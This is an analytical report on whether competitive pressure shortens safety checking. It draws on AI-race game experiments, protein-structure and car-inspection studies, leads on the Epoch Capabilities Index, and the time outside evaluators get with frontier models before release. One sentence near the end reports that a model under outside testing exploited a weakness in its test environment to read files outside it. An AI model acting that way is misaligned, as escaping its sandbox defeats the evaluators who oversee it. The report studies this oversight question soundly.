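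Kassab and Xie also describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Players were more likely to cooperate when they started level than when one started ahead, but those who started level stopped cooperating as they approached the finish. This suggests that tied developers might pace themselves for a while, but might stop doing so as they get close to the prize.

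### Which predictions the experiments can test

A follower in the AI-race game can still win. The gap changes by at most half a step per round, so the follower has to draw level before taking the lead, but a temporary tie carries no penalty because the prize depends only on the final position. The game is therefore closest to the leapfrogging version of the ladder model, in which followers test least. Players took more risks after falling behind, which agrees with that prediction, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. The game can't be used to check the prediction that followers test longer than tied firms when their next release can only bring them level.

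This evidence also cannot show whether risk-taking peaks at a tie, as the ladder model predicts when followers can only draw level. Fernández Domingos and Han fitted a straight line relating risk-taking to the gap between players, and a straight line cannot peak in the middle. Pham and colleagues counted players tied for first place as leaders. In both studies, tied winners always shared the whole prize, which corresponds to the weakest competition in the one-step model. Only the Zurich experiments also tested fiercer competition.

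How players responded to a rival's Unsafe move is somewhat relevant to the prediction that testing windows shrink when a rival is about to release. A rival that speeds up is more likely to win, and players responded by speeding up too. But they could have been retaliating, and the game had no release date to beat.

The caps on setback risk bear on the prediction that developers test longer when they have more to lose. In the testing formula, each doubling of the loss adds the same amount of testing, so raising the cap from 60 to 90 per cent should have less than a quarter of the effect of raising it from 10 to 60. If the larger increase reduced Unsafe play by 8 percentage points, the smaller one should have reduced it by about 2. The comparison between the 60 and 90 per cent caps had a margin of error of about 6 points, too large to detect such a small change. The failure of that registered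 prediction is therefore weak evidence against the ladder model.

An experiment on cutting corners would also need some players without a rival, for comparison. Every player in the AI-race games had at least one rival.

None of these experiments involved real testing or real companies, and the stakes were small. Players in the online AI-race game could earn at most £5 on top of a fixed fee. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the game leaves out the harm an untested model could do to its maker's rivals or the public.

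## Has competition shortened or weakened checking in other industries?

Competition has weakened checking in at least two kinds of work: solving protein structures and inspecting cars. Economists have tested the ladder model on real companies, but they measured how much the companies innovated, not how carefully they checked their products.

### The inverted U in British industry

Aghion and colleagues found the inverted U in data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange. The companies belonged to 17 industries, some of which had too few firms in some years, leaving 354 yearly observations.

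Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by the average number of American patents that an industry's firms took out in a year, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. To measure competition, they calculated each firm's profit margin by subtracting the cost of capital from operating profit and dividing the result by sales. An industry's competition score is one minus its average margin, so a 5 per cent margin gives a score of 0.95.

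Innovation peaked at a score of about 0.95, which was also the median. The preferred estimate compares each industry with itself over time. It implies that, compared with the peak, an industry would produce 36 per cent fewer patents with a 10 per cent margin and 31 per cent fewer with a 1 per cent margin.

Innovation can also affect competition, for example if a successful firm drives out its rivals. Aghion and colleagues therefore looked at changes in competition caused by government policy, such as the privatisations of the Thatcher years and the European single market, and found almost the same curve.

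They also tested whether competition has a stronger effect where firms are technologically close, as the model predicts. They measured closeness by how far firms' productivity fell below that of the industry's most productive firm. Industries with below-median gaps innovated more at every level of competition, and their inverted U was steeper. More competitive industries had wider gaps, which fits the prediction that fierce competition makes ties rarer.

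The original curve was a quadratic, which has to fall after its peak even if innovation actually levels off. Gelman (2025), in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"*, instead fitted a bent line that could rise and then fall but didn't have to. In this model, the probability that innovation first rises with competition and then falls was above 99 per cent. However, this result assumes that the curve has the same shape in every industry. Gelman also remained concerned about how well patents and profit margins measure innovation and competition.

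Hashmi's *Competition and Innovation: The Inverted-U Relationship Revisited* (2013) found a different pattern among publicly traded American manufacturers, whose innovation fell slightly as competition increased. Hashmi suggests that American firms were further apart technologically than British ones, and found support for this in the data. Competition would then discourage innovation among firms that had fallen behind more than it encouraged innovation among evenly matched firms trying to escape it. But the two countries' results may also differ because they come from different data and samples.

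The British and American results are about whole industries, so they can't show how a leader behaves compared with a follower. Patents also don't indicate how carefully a firm tests its products.

### Rushed protein structures

Biologists who work out the shape of a protein compete to publish it first. Hill and Stein tested their model of rushed research on 20,434 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The archive scores every structure on the same measures, such as how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed shape fits them.

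Hill and Stein measured how attractive each protein was as a target by predicting how often other scientists would cite its structure, using only facts available before anyone had solved it, such as which organism the protein came from. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this measure with proteins at the 10th.

Teams raced each other on about 6 per cent of the less promising proteins, and the share was 3.8 percentage points higher for the more promising ones. Scientists typically took 1.8 years after collecting their X-ray data to finish a less promising protein, and about two and a half months less to finish a more promising one. The quality of the more promising structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move a structure from the middle of the ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

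Difficulty seems to explain only a small part of the lower quality of work on promising proteins. When Hill and Stein controlled for protein size, which is a good predictor of difficulty, the quality difference shrank by only about a tenth. Individual researchers also did worse work on their more promising proteins, although the difference in time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

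Better evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to determine the structures of as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, so they have less to gain from being first. Their work was about as good as other scientists' on unpromising proteins, but 0.4 standard deviations better on promising ones. Other scientists also worked faster on promising proteins than on unpromising ones, while the structural-genomics groups took slightly longer.

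A short completion time was not in itself a sign of poor work. The structural-genomics groups finished in 0.6 years on average, compared with 1.7 years for everyone else, and produced better structures on average. They worked on simpler proteins and usually didn't write a paper.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those asked to imagine a project on which a rival was almost certainly working too said they would finish it in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told to imagine that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, scoring 3.4 per cent lower on an index of six kinds of check.

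The biologists therefore expected a rival to make them much faster but only a little less careful. They may have been reluctant to admit they would skip checks, even in an anonymous survey. Scientists in nine other fields also said they would work faster if they had a rival.

Later teams recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing by solving the same protein structures again. This usually required a new experiment, and replicating a typical structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Quality-ladder models leave out such costs because they assume researchers can build freely on earlier work.

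### Lenient car inspections in New York

Competition can also make checkers more lenient without making them hurry. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a fixed fee, so they can't compete on price. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. When a driver leaves, the garage also loses their repair work, which is worth far more than the test.

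*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. The pass rate was 93 per cent. Without any controls, it was 0.07 percentage points higher for each extra garage within 0.2 miles. Because only 7 per cent of cars failed, this small difference is equivalent to about one in every hundred failing cars passing instead for each extra rival.

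The table shows the effect of each extra rival after controlling for the car's model, age and mileage, the test year and the neighbourhood.

| Group | Change in pass rate per extra rival (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All tests | +0.09 |
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Established garages | +0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | +0.29 |
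| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | −0.06 (not significant) |

The best evidence that garages were bending the rules is that rivals affected the pass rate only for older cars. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before the test, but this also resets the car's own checks of its emissions system. Older cars could pass with two of these checks incomplete and newer cars with only one, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars.

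Bennett and colleagues also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department. These garages have no customers to lose, and they did not pass more cars when other garages were nearby. The results for luxury cars fit the same explanation, because their owners are less likely to switch garages.

New garages responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones. A new garage, like a follower that could take the lead, has a lot to gain from winning customers quickly. It also has little time to do so, since about three quarters of new garages stopped testing within two years. But the parallel to ladder models is loose, because a new garage has no technological gap to close.

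### When a monopoly ends

The effect in New York may be small because most garages already had plenty of competition. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies Chile, where the government decides how many firms can inspect cars in each area. About half of the more than 50 local markets had a single firm, and a quarter had two. Between 2013 and 2024, the government set out to add competitors in 13 markets, mainly because the number of cars had grown.

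Barahona and colleagues used over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old to compare the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived. The competitor's arrival made cars nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass the whole inspection at existing firms. The emissions pass rate rose from 90 to about 95 per cent, so firms rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution in the affected markets rose by about 20 per cent.

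Most of the change came when a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which already had several inspection firms, and also found almost no effect. A study of a market that already has several firms can therefore miss most of the effect of competition.

Pass rates began to rise at least six months before the new competitor opened. The existing firms knew about a year in advance that it was coming, and Barahona and colleagues think these firms wanted a reputation for easy passes. The ladder model also predicts weaker testing when a rival is about to arrive, but in the model a developer is hurrying to release first, whereas the Chilean firms were trying to keep their customers.

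### When customers benefit from strict checks

With competition, the pass rate for Chile's car safety inspections also rose by about 5 percentage points. If customers reward safety, competition might have been expected to make these inspections stricter, because faulty brakes could hurt the driver, whereas a driver gains if a polluting car passes, since other people breathe most of the fumes.

Barahona and colleagues nevertheless found no effect on traffic accidents. They suggest that drivers still learn about faults even when their car passes, and then repair them or drive more carefully. Accidents also have many other causes, so a small effect would be hard to detect. Inspections became 26 per cent shorter, which could mean better service or less careful work.

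In other markets, competition may well improve safety. Bennett and colleagues note that firms facing strong competition risk losing customers if quality is poor, and they give health outcomes as one example. They chose a market where customers want lenient tests, so their results can't show how often competition makes checks stricter elsewhere. The same limit applies to the Chilean study.

### What carries over to AI

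The protein races are the closer parallel to a developer that shortens its own tests. In both cases, the people who did the work also decide when it is good enough to release, and they bear only some of the consequences if it isn't.

The car inspections are more like external evaluation. A developer can decide which evaluators get access to its models, so an evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to be lenient. Competition between evaluators could make that reason stronger. Bennett and colleagues describe a similar case in finance, where bond issuers pay for the ratings. They cite Becker and Milbourn, who found in 2011 that bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market.

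In New York, competition had no visible effect on the testing of newer cars, where the rules left mechanics less room to manipulate the test. This suggests that detailed rules can help. Fixed requirements for AI testing might help in the same way if outsiders could check that developers followed them.

The effect of competition on AI testing is much harder to measure, because these studies compare thousands of similar cases and there are far fewer frontier AI releases. Among scientists outside the structural-genomics groups, the time spent on a protein had a standard deviation of 1.8 years. With that much variation, a researcher would need about 1,300 promising proteins and 1,300 unpromising ones to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of two and a half months. Testing periods for AI models may vary less, but a researcher would still need enough releases with and without a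 close rival.

The quality difference was much larger relative to normal variation, so about 32 proteins of each kind would be enough to detect it. But that calculation depends on the archive's common quality scores, and tests of AI models have no equivalent score. A missed danger may also never cause harm, or the harm may be impossible to trace. AI development has no obvious counterpart to the structural-genomics groups, which do the same work as their competitors but have less to gain from being first.

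Another difference is that thousands of small garages and research teams competed in these markets, and a new garage had little reputation to lose. A large AI developer has more to lose, which should make it more careful. But size and heavy penalties don't guarantee strict checks, as the Chilean firms became more lenient even though they could lose their right to operate.

Hill and Stein's results support the prediction that teams shorten the work before release when they are likely to have a rival. But the protein teams didn't know whether they were ahead or behind, so the results can't show whether leaders, followers or tied firms shorten that work most.

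## How close are the leading AI developers to one another?

Between February 2024 and August 2026, the company with the best released model was typically about seven weeks ahead of its closest rival. A second group of developers was four to six months behind in August 2026. These figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale of capability.

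### How the index works

Developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark becomes useless for comparing the best models once they all get nearly everything right. Epoch AI explains that the index avoids both problems by linking benchmarks together, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same one. Doing well on a hard benchmark raises a model's score more, and a benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it.

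*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the approach. It resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Raising the score from 20 to 80 per cent therefore takes about 13 more points of capability on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

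This formula uses only the differences between scores, so the zero point is arbitrary, and a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more capable than one at 130. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every other score has a margin of error, about 3 points either way for the best models of mid-2026.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year before that. The pace increased when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. At 14 points a year, one point represents about 26 days of progress, and a 5-point gap represents a little over four months.

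### Who has led, and for how long

OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. The longest lead since then was 98 days, by OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from Claude 3 Opus to June 2026, and their median lead was about seven weeks.

In Epoch's data of 1 September 2026, a new model took the lead 17 times, but the leading company changed only nine times. In the other eight cases, OpenAI beat its own record. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported in July 2026 that the lead had changed hands 17 times, counting each new leading model, including those from the same company.

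OpenAI also held the lead for about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026. Google led twice, for about three weeks each time. Anthropic led for 40 days and then for 84.

According to ProPakistani, Anthropic regained the lead in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, having last held it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier. Latent Space (2026) reports that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 at the start of September, and that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra later that month and beat Fable 5.1 on many measures.

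Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Two days later, *The Epoch Brief* reported its score as 174. The previous high was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra. On 17 November, Epoch reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2.

A 5-point lead, equal to four months of normal progress, had therefore disappeared in about a week. OpenAI can't have trained a new model in that time, so it must already have been close behind when Fable 5.2 came out. A gap in months measures how far apart two released models are, but not how long the follower will need to catch up.

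The conversion from points to months may also be out of date. The record rose by 11.5 points in the five months to November, about twice the usual pace, and Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the trend line. If the faster pace continued, a 5-point gap would equal only about two months.

### Did new leaders draw level first?

If new leaders usually caught up with the old leader before overtaking it, AI development resembles the step-by-step ladder more than the leapfrogging one. The table shows all nine times the lead passed from one company to another up to August 2026, calculated from Epoch's data. The fourth column compares the new leader's best earlier model with the leading model at the time.

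| Date | New leader | Company | Points behind before | Points ahead after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 1.0 | 6.6 |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 6.5 | 2.0 |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 2.0 | 2.4 |
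| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 4.0 | 0.8 |

How many of the nine were jumps from behind depends on how close two scores must be to count as a tie. If only identical scores count, all nine were, but two models almost never get exactly the same score. When Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models, it treats scores within 1 point as equal. A margin of 3 points is closer to the measurement error.

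| Scores count as tied if within | From behind into the lead | From a tie into the lead | From behind into a tie | Tied before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 point | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 points | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Leapfrogging is common with a 1-point margin but has never happened with a 3-point margin. Epoch's 90 per cent intervals for individual models also make it uncertain whether any company has gone from behind to ahead in a single release. Only Google's two challenges started from a score whose interval lay entirely below the leader's, and only OpenAI's o1-mini ended up clearly above the model it replaced.

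OpenAI was always less than 3 points behind when it regained the lead, while Anthropic and Google usually had a larger gap to close. Other releases came close to the lead without taking it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within 0.9 points of o1 in February 2025, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's o3-pro that July. Google released the next leader about four weeks after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI did so about four weeks after Grok 4.

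The leading company was within 1 point of its closest rival for 22 per cent of the time between February 2024 and mid-August 2026, and within 3 points for 70 per cent. The median gap was 2 points. The largest gap was 7.5 points, just after OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. It lasted about a month before the Chinese company DeepSeek reduced it to 3 points.

### The second group

By mid-August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were nearly tied, and every other developer was at least 5 points behind. The table converts each gap into months at a rate of 14 points a year.

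| Company | Best released model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6.1 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 6.3 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
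| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Google's position may look worse than it was. Flash is its line of smaller models, and Google had not released a larger "Pro" model since February. A company is usually furthest behind the leader just before its next big release.

Models whose weights anyone can download were four months behind the best closed models on average between January and May 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap in score was 8 points, or nearly seven months of progress at the usual pace. The two figures differ mainly because Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older leading model once the older one is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

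Open models may lag closed ones by even longer than that. They tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily for the public tests. Developers of closed models also don't always release their most capable ones.

Epoch found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to about the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. By the same method, Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind when Moonshot released it in July 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open.

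### How reliable the gaps are

The ranking of the top two models has changed without either company releasing anything, because Epoch recalculates old scores whenever it adds benchmarks and models. In mid-June 2026, Epoch put Fable 5 one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro. In the data for Epoch's study of how long leads last, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 0.3 points, and in the September data Fable 5 led by 0.8. If the errors in the two September scores were independent, the chance that Fable 5 was really ahead would be about 60 per cent.

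An average over many abilities can also hide large differences in particular ones. Claude Opus 5 came first on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported in summer 2026, although it was 0.9 points below Fable 5 on Epoch's. Both models are Anthropic's, so the same company led both indexes. But a developer that is behind overall could be ahead in coding, and might feel the most pressure from its strongest rival in coding.

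Epoch calculates the index scores only after models are released, so a developer deciding when to stop testing has to guess what its rivals are about to release. It may think it is tied when the index shows a clear lead, or think its lead is safe just before a rival overtakes it.

### Which ladder this resembles

OpenAI extended its own lead eight times, which doesn't fit the one-step model, in which a leader stops doing research. The model that doesn't cap the gap between companies fits better, because its leaders have a reason to continue research when each step is small. The median rise from one leading AI model to the next was 2 points, so a company in the second group was roughly three steps behind in August 2026.

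The mixed model in *Catching-up or Leapfrogging* best matches the front-runners. In that model, a follower that succeeds sometimes draws level with the leader and sometimes passes it. With a 1-point margin for ties, followers that caught up went straight into the lead about half the time, if Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 are counted as only drawing level. With a 3-point margin, no follower went straight into the lead.

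The choice between those two margins may matter less for testing than it seems. In that model's main example, followers put in more effort than tied firms only when more than nine in ten successes are leapfrogs, and leapfrogging is rarer than that at either margin. If the gains from a release follow the same pattern, developers can be expected to test least when they are tied.

The second group should test longer if its members have as much to lose from a bad release as the first group does, because their next release would usually bring them level with the leader at best. Only Anthropic in 2024 and Google in 2025 took the lead from more than 5 points behind. By August 2026, xAI, Meta and the Chinese companies had never led.

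## How long do outside testers get before a release, and does it track the gap between rivals?

Since September 2024, outside testers have usually had between three days and three weeks with a new frontier model before its release. The length of access shows no clear relation to the developer's lead over its closest rival or its distance behind the leader, but both the length of access and the gap are known for only ten releases. OpenAI's testing periods fit the ladder model somewhat better when compared with the timing of rivals' releases. Testers had less time when a rival's model came out no more than three days before OpenAI's than when it had been out for about two and a half to four weeks. But two of the shortest testing periods came when no strong rival model had been released for months.

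### The documented windows

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the fullest public list of testing times and runs to April 2026. It quotes system cards and evaluators' reports, but Claude Opus 4.6 did the research and miclchen only spot-checked it. Two entries have independent support. METR also says it had four weeks of access to GPT-5, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates AI companies on safety, gives the same starting date for the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

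The six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from an April 2025 Financial Times report, as described in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The final column counts Mondays to Fridays and ignores public holidays.

| Model | Release | Outside testers | Window | Weekdays |
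|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Various experts | About six months | About 130 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Red-teamers | About ten weeks | About 50 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week | 5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to three weeks | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks of work, four of access | 15 to 20 |
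| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Under a week | 5 at most |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June and July 2026 | Four private companies | 23 days to the preview, 36 to general release | 17 or 26 |
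| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 at most |

The first two rows show how long the whole testing programme lasted, not how long any one tester had access. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before its release. Red-teamers had versions of GPT-4o from early March 2024, which miclchen calculated was ten weeks before launch.

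Testing windows can differ as much within one release as between releases. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, while its American counterpart had a week. METR had 12 days with o1-mini but 6 with o1-preview, which OpenAI released on the same day. A row in the table may therefore reflect who the tester was more than how rushed the developer was.

The table has no rows for Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, but outsiders may still have tested them, and their developers may have disclosed the dates. An Anthropic executive said outsiders had attacked Fable 5 to look for weaknesses before its release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

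METR's records have gaps too. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its model evaluations by date, but includes no reports on Google or xAI models, and none between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both released leading models during that period.

### The European yardstick of 20 business days

The European Union's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

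Of the eight models in the table that were released after the Code appeared, only two had a testing window of at least 20 days on any count. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August, but worked on the evaluation for only three weeks. The companies testing GPT-5.6 Sol had 17 weekdays before OpenAI gave it to selected customers and 26 before everyone could use it. For the other six models, the longest documented window was 10 weekdays.

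A shorter window doesn't prove that a developer broke the Code. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories can skip outside evaluators if a model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one, or if they can't find qualified evaluators after a reasonable effort. An evaluator not listed in the table may also have had more time.

The median lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index lasted about seven weeks, so a developer that delayed a new leading model by 20 business days would lose more than half of a typical lead. Charnock and colleagues add that the developer has to spend staff time overseeing a longer evaluation.

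### What companies and testers report

In its November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. OpenAI answered two to three weeks, Google DeepMind three to five weeks, and xAI more than five weeks. xAI did not name its evaluators, so outsiders cannot check its answer. OpenAI's answer matches the three weeks METR spent working on GPT-5, although four weeks passed between first access and release.

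Testers have described much shorter periods. The Financial Times reported that some people testing o3 had only days, and people involved in the testing said this was because OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. This is the most direct evidence that competition shortened a testing period.

The documented dates for o3 don't fit that account well. METR had at least 15 days with o3 and its smaller sibling o4-mini, more than twice as long as it had with o1-preview or GPT-4.5. Both could be true if other testers had less time than METR. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient, in which case a shorter window would not necessarily leave more risk.

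In July 2026, some testers again said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and usage limits prevented large tests.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said that companies let evaluators in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He called short windows and limited access "downstream of this problem". His explanation would also apply to a developer with a huge lead over its rivals, which could give evaluators just three days if they had no power to insist on more.

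### Windows and gaps side by side

The next table lists ten of the testing windows with the developer's position on the Epoch Capabilities Index just before the release, starting with the smallest gaps. "At least" means that the exact figure is unknown, but every company other than the top two was at least that far behind.

| Model | Developer's position before release (points) | Outside window (days) |
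|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.6 ahead | 21 to 28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 behind | 23 or 36 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.8 behind in mid-August | 3 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.9 ahead | 7 |
| o1-preview | 1.0 behind | 6 |
| o3 | 2.0 behind | 15 to 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 2.0 behind | 3 (working days) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.8 behind | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 2.8 behind | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | At least 3 behind | 7 |

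The ladder model predicts that testing windows shrink as the gap closes. The median window was 7 days for the five releases with a gap of 1 point or less and 8 days for the five with a wider gap, using the shorter figure where there are two. This difference is in the predicted direction but far too small to mean anything. It could also reflect a difference between the two companies, since all five close releases were OpenAI's and three of the other five were Anthropic's.

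A fairer comparison keeps the developer and the evaluator the same. METR's windows for five OpenAI models were 6 days (o1-preview), 7 days (GPT-4.5), 15 to 21 days (o3), 21 days of work (GPT-5) and 14 days (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max). The rank correlation between these windows and the gap between rivals is −0.05 if METR had o3 for three weeks, and −0.2 if it had o3 for 15 days. A clearly positive correlation would support the ladder model. But with five cases, only a perfect correlation would be statistically significant, so this comparison could hardly have confirmed the model's prediction even if it is true.

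The UK institute's record with Anthropic seems to fit the ladder model better. Before release, the institute had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for about a week, Opus 4.5 for 8 days and Opus 4.6 for 3 working days. Anthropic was behind when it released all three. In September 2026, when Anthropic had drawn roughly level with OpenAI, the institute had no access to Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out.

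Even here, the cut from 8 days to 3 came while Anthropic was still at least 2 points behind. One institute was left out, but Mythos 5.1 still had outside testing from another partner. Anthropic reported that this partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside that environment.

A researcher would need a much longer list to detect a difference as large as the one in the testing example, where a follower tests for 0.9 weeks longer than a tied firm. The twelve windows since September 2024 have a standard deviation of about 6.6 days, so an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference would require about 18 releases by followers and 18 by tied firms.

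### GPT-5 as a test case

GPT-5 looks like the clearest counterexample to the ladder model, under which a tied firm should hurry. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's best model, the narrowest gap in the table. METR got its first version of GPT-5 the day after Grok 4 came out, and still had the longest testing window of any single evaluator in the table.

The Code of Practice appeared the day METR got access, so it can hardly have prompted OpenAI to arrange the evaluation, though OpenAI may have anticipated the 20-day figure. If the Code had lengthened testing in general, later testing windows should also have been long. METR had only two weeks with the next OpenAI model on its list, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although that model was closely related to GPT-5 and METR could reuse much of its earlier work.

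A better explanation is that much of the window may not have delayed GPT-5's release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors received early versions of the model as well as candidates for the final one, so METR probably started while OpenAI was still working on it. Testing that runs alongside development doesn't delay the release, so even a firm tied with its rival has no reason to cut it.

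The relevant figure would be the number of days between the end of development and the release. METR sent its preliminary results to OpenAI on 1 August, six days before GPT-5 launched. If OpenAI had no other reason to wait, the outside evaluation delayed the release by at most about a week.

The same problem affects the other long window. The four companies that tested GPT-5.6 Sol had access from 3 June 2026, and OpenAI kept changing the safeguards in response to what they found. When testing began, OpenAI was 4 points ahead of Anthropic. Six days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and took the lead by 0.8 points. OpenAI still waited another 17 days before its preview.

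We can infer little about competition from the 13 days between GPT-5.6's preview and its general release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company began with a small group of partners because the US government had asked it to.

### When a rival has just released a model

The ladder model also predicts that testing windows shrink when a rival's release is imminent. Outsiders can see when rivals' models came out but don't know what a developer expected its rivals to do, so this table gives the time since a rival last took the lead or came within 1 point of it.

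| OpenAI model | Last such release by a rival | Time since then | Outside window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Gemini 3 Pro | 1 day | 14 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | A few days at most | 3 days |
| GPT-4.5 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 days | 7 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (preview) | Claude Fable 5 | 17 days | 23 days |
| o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days | 15 to 21 days |
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 | 29 days | 21 to 28 days |
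| o1-preview | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12 weeks | 6 days |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | About 5 months | 8 days |

Outside testers had two weeks or less to test OpenAI's model when a rival's model came out up to three days before it. They had at least 15 days when the rival's model had been out for two and a half to just over four weeks.

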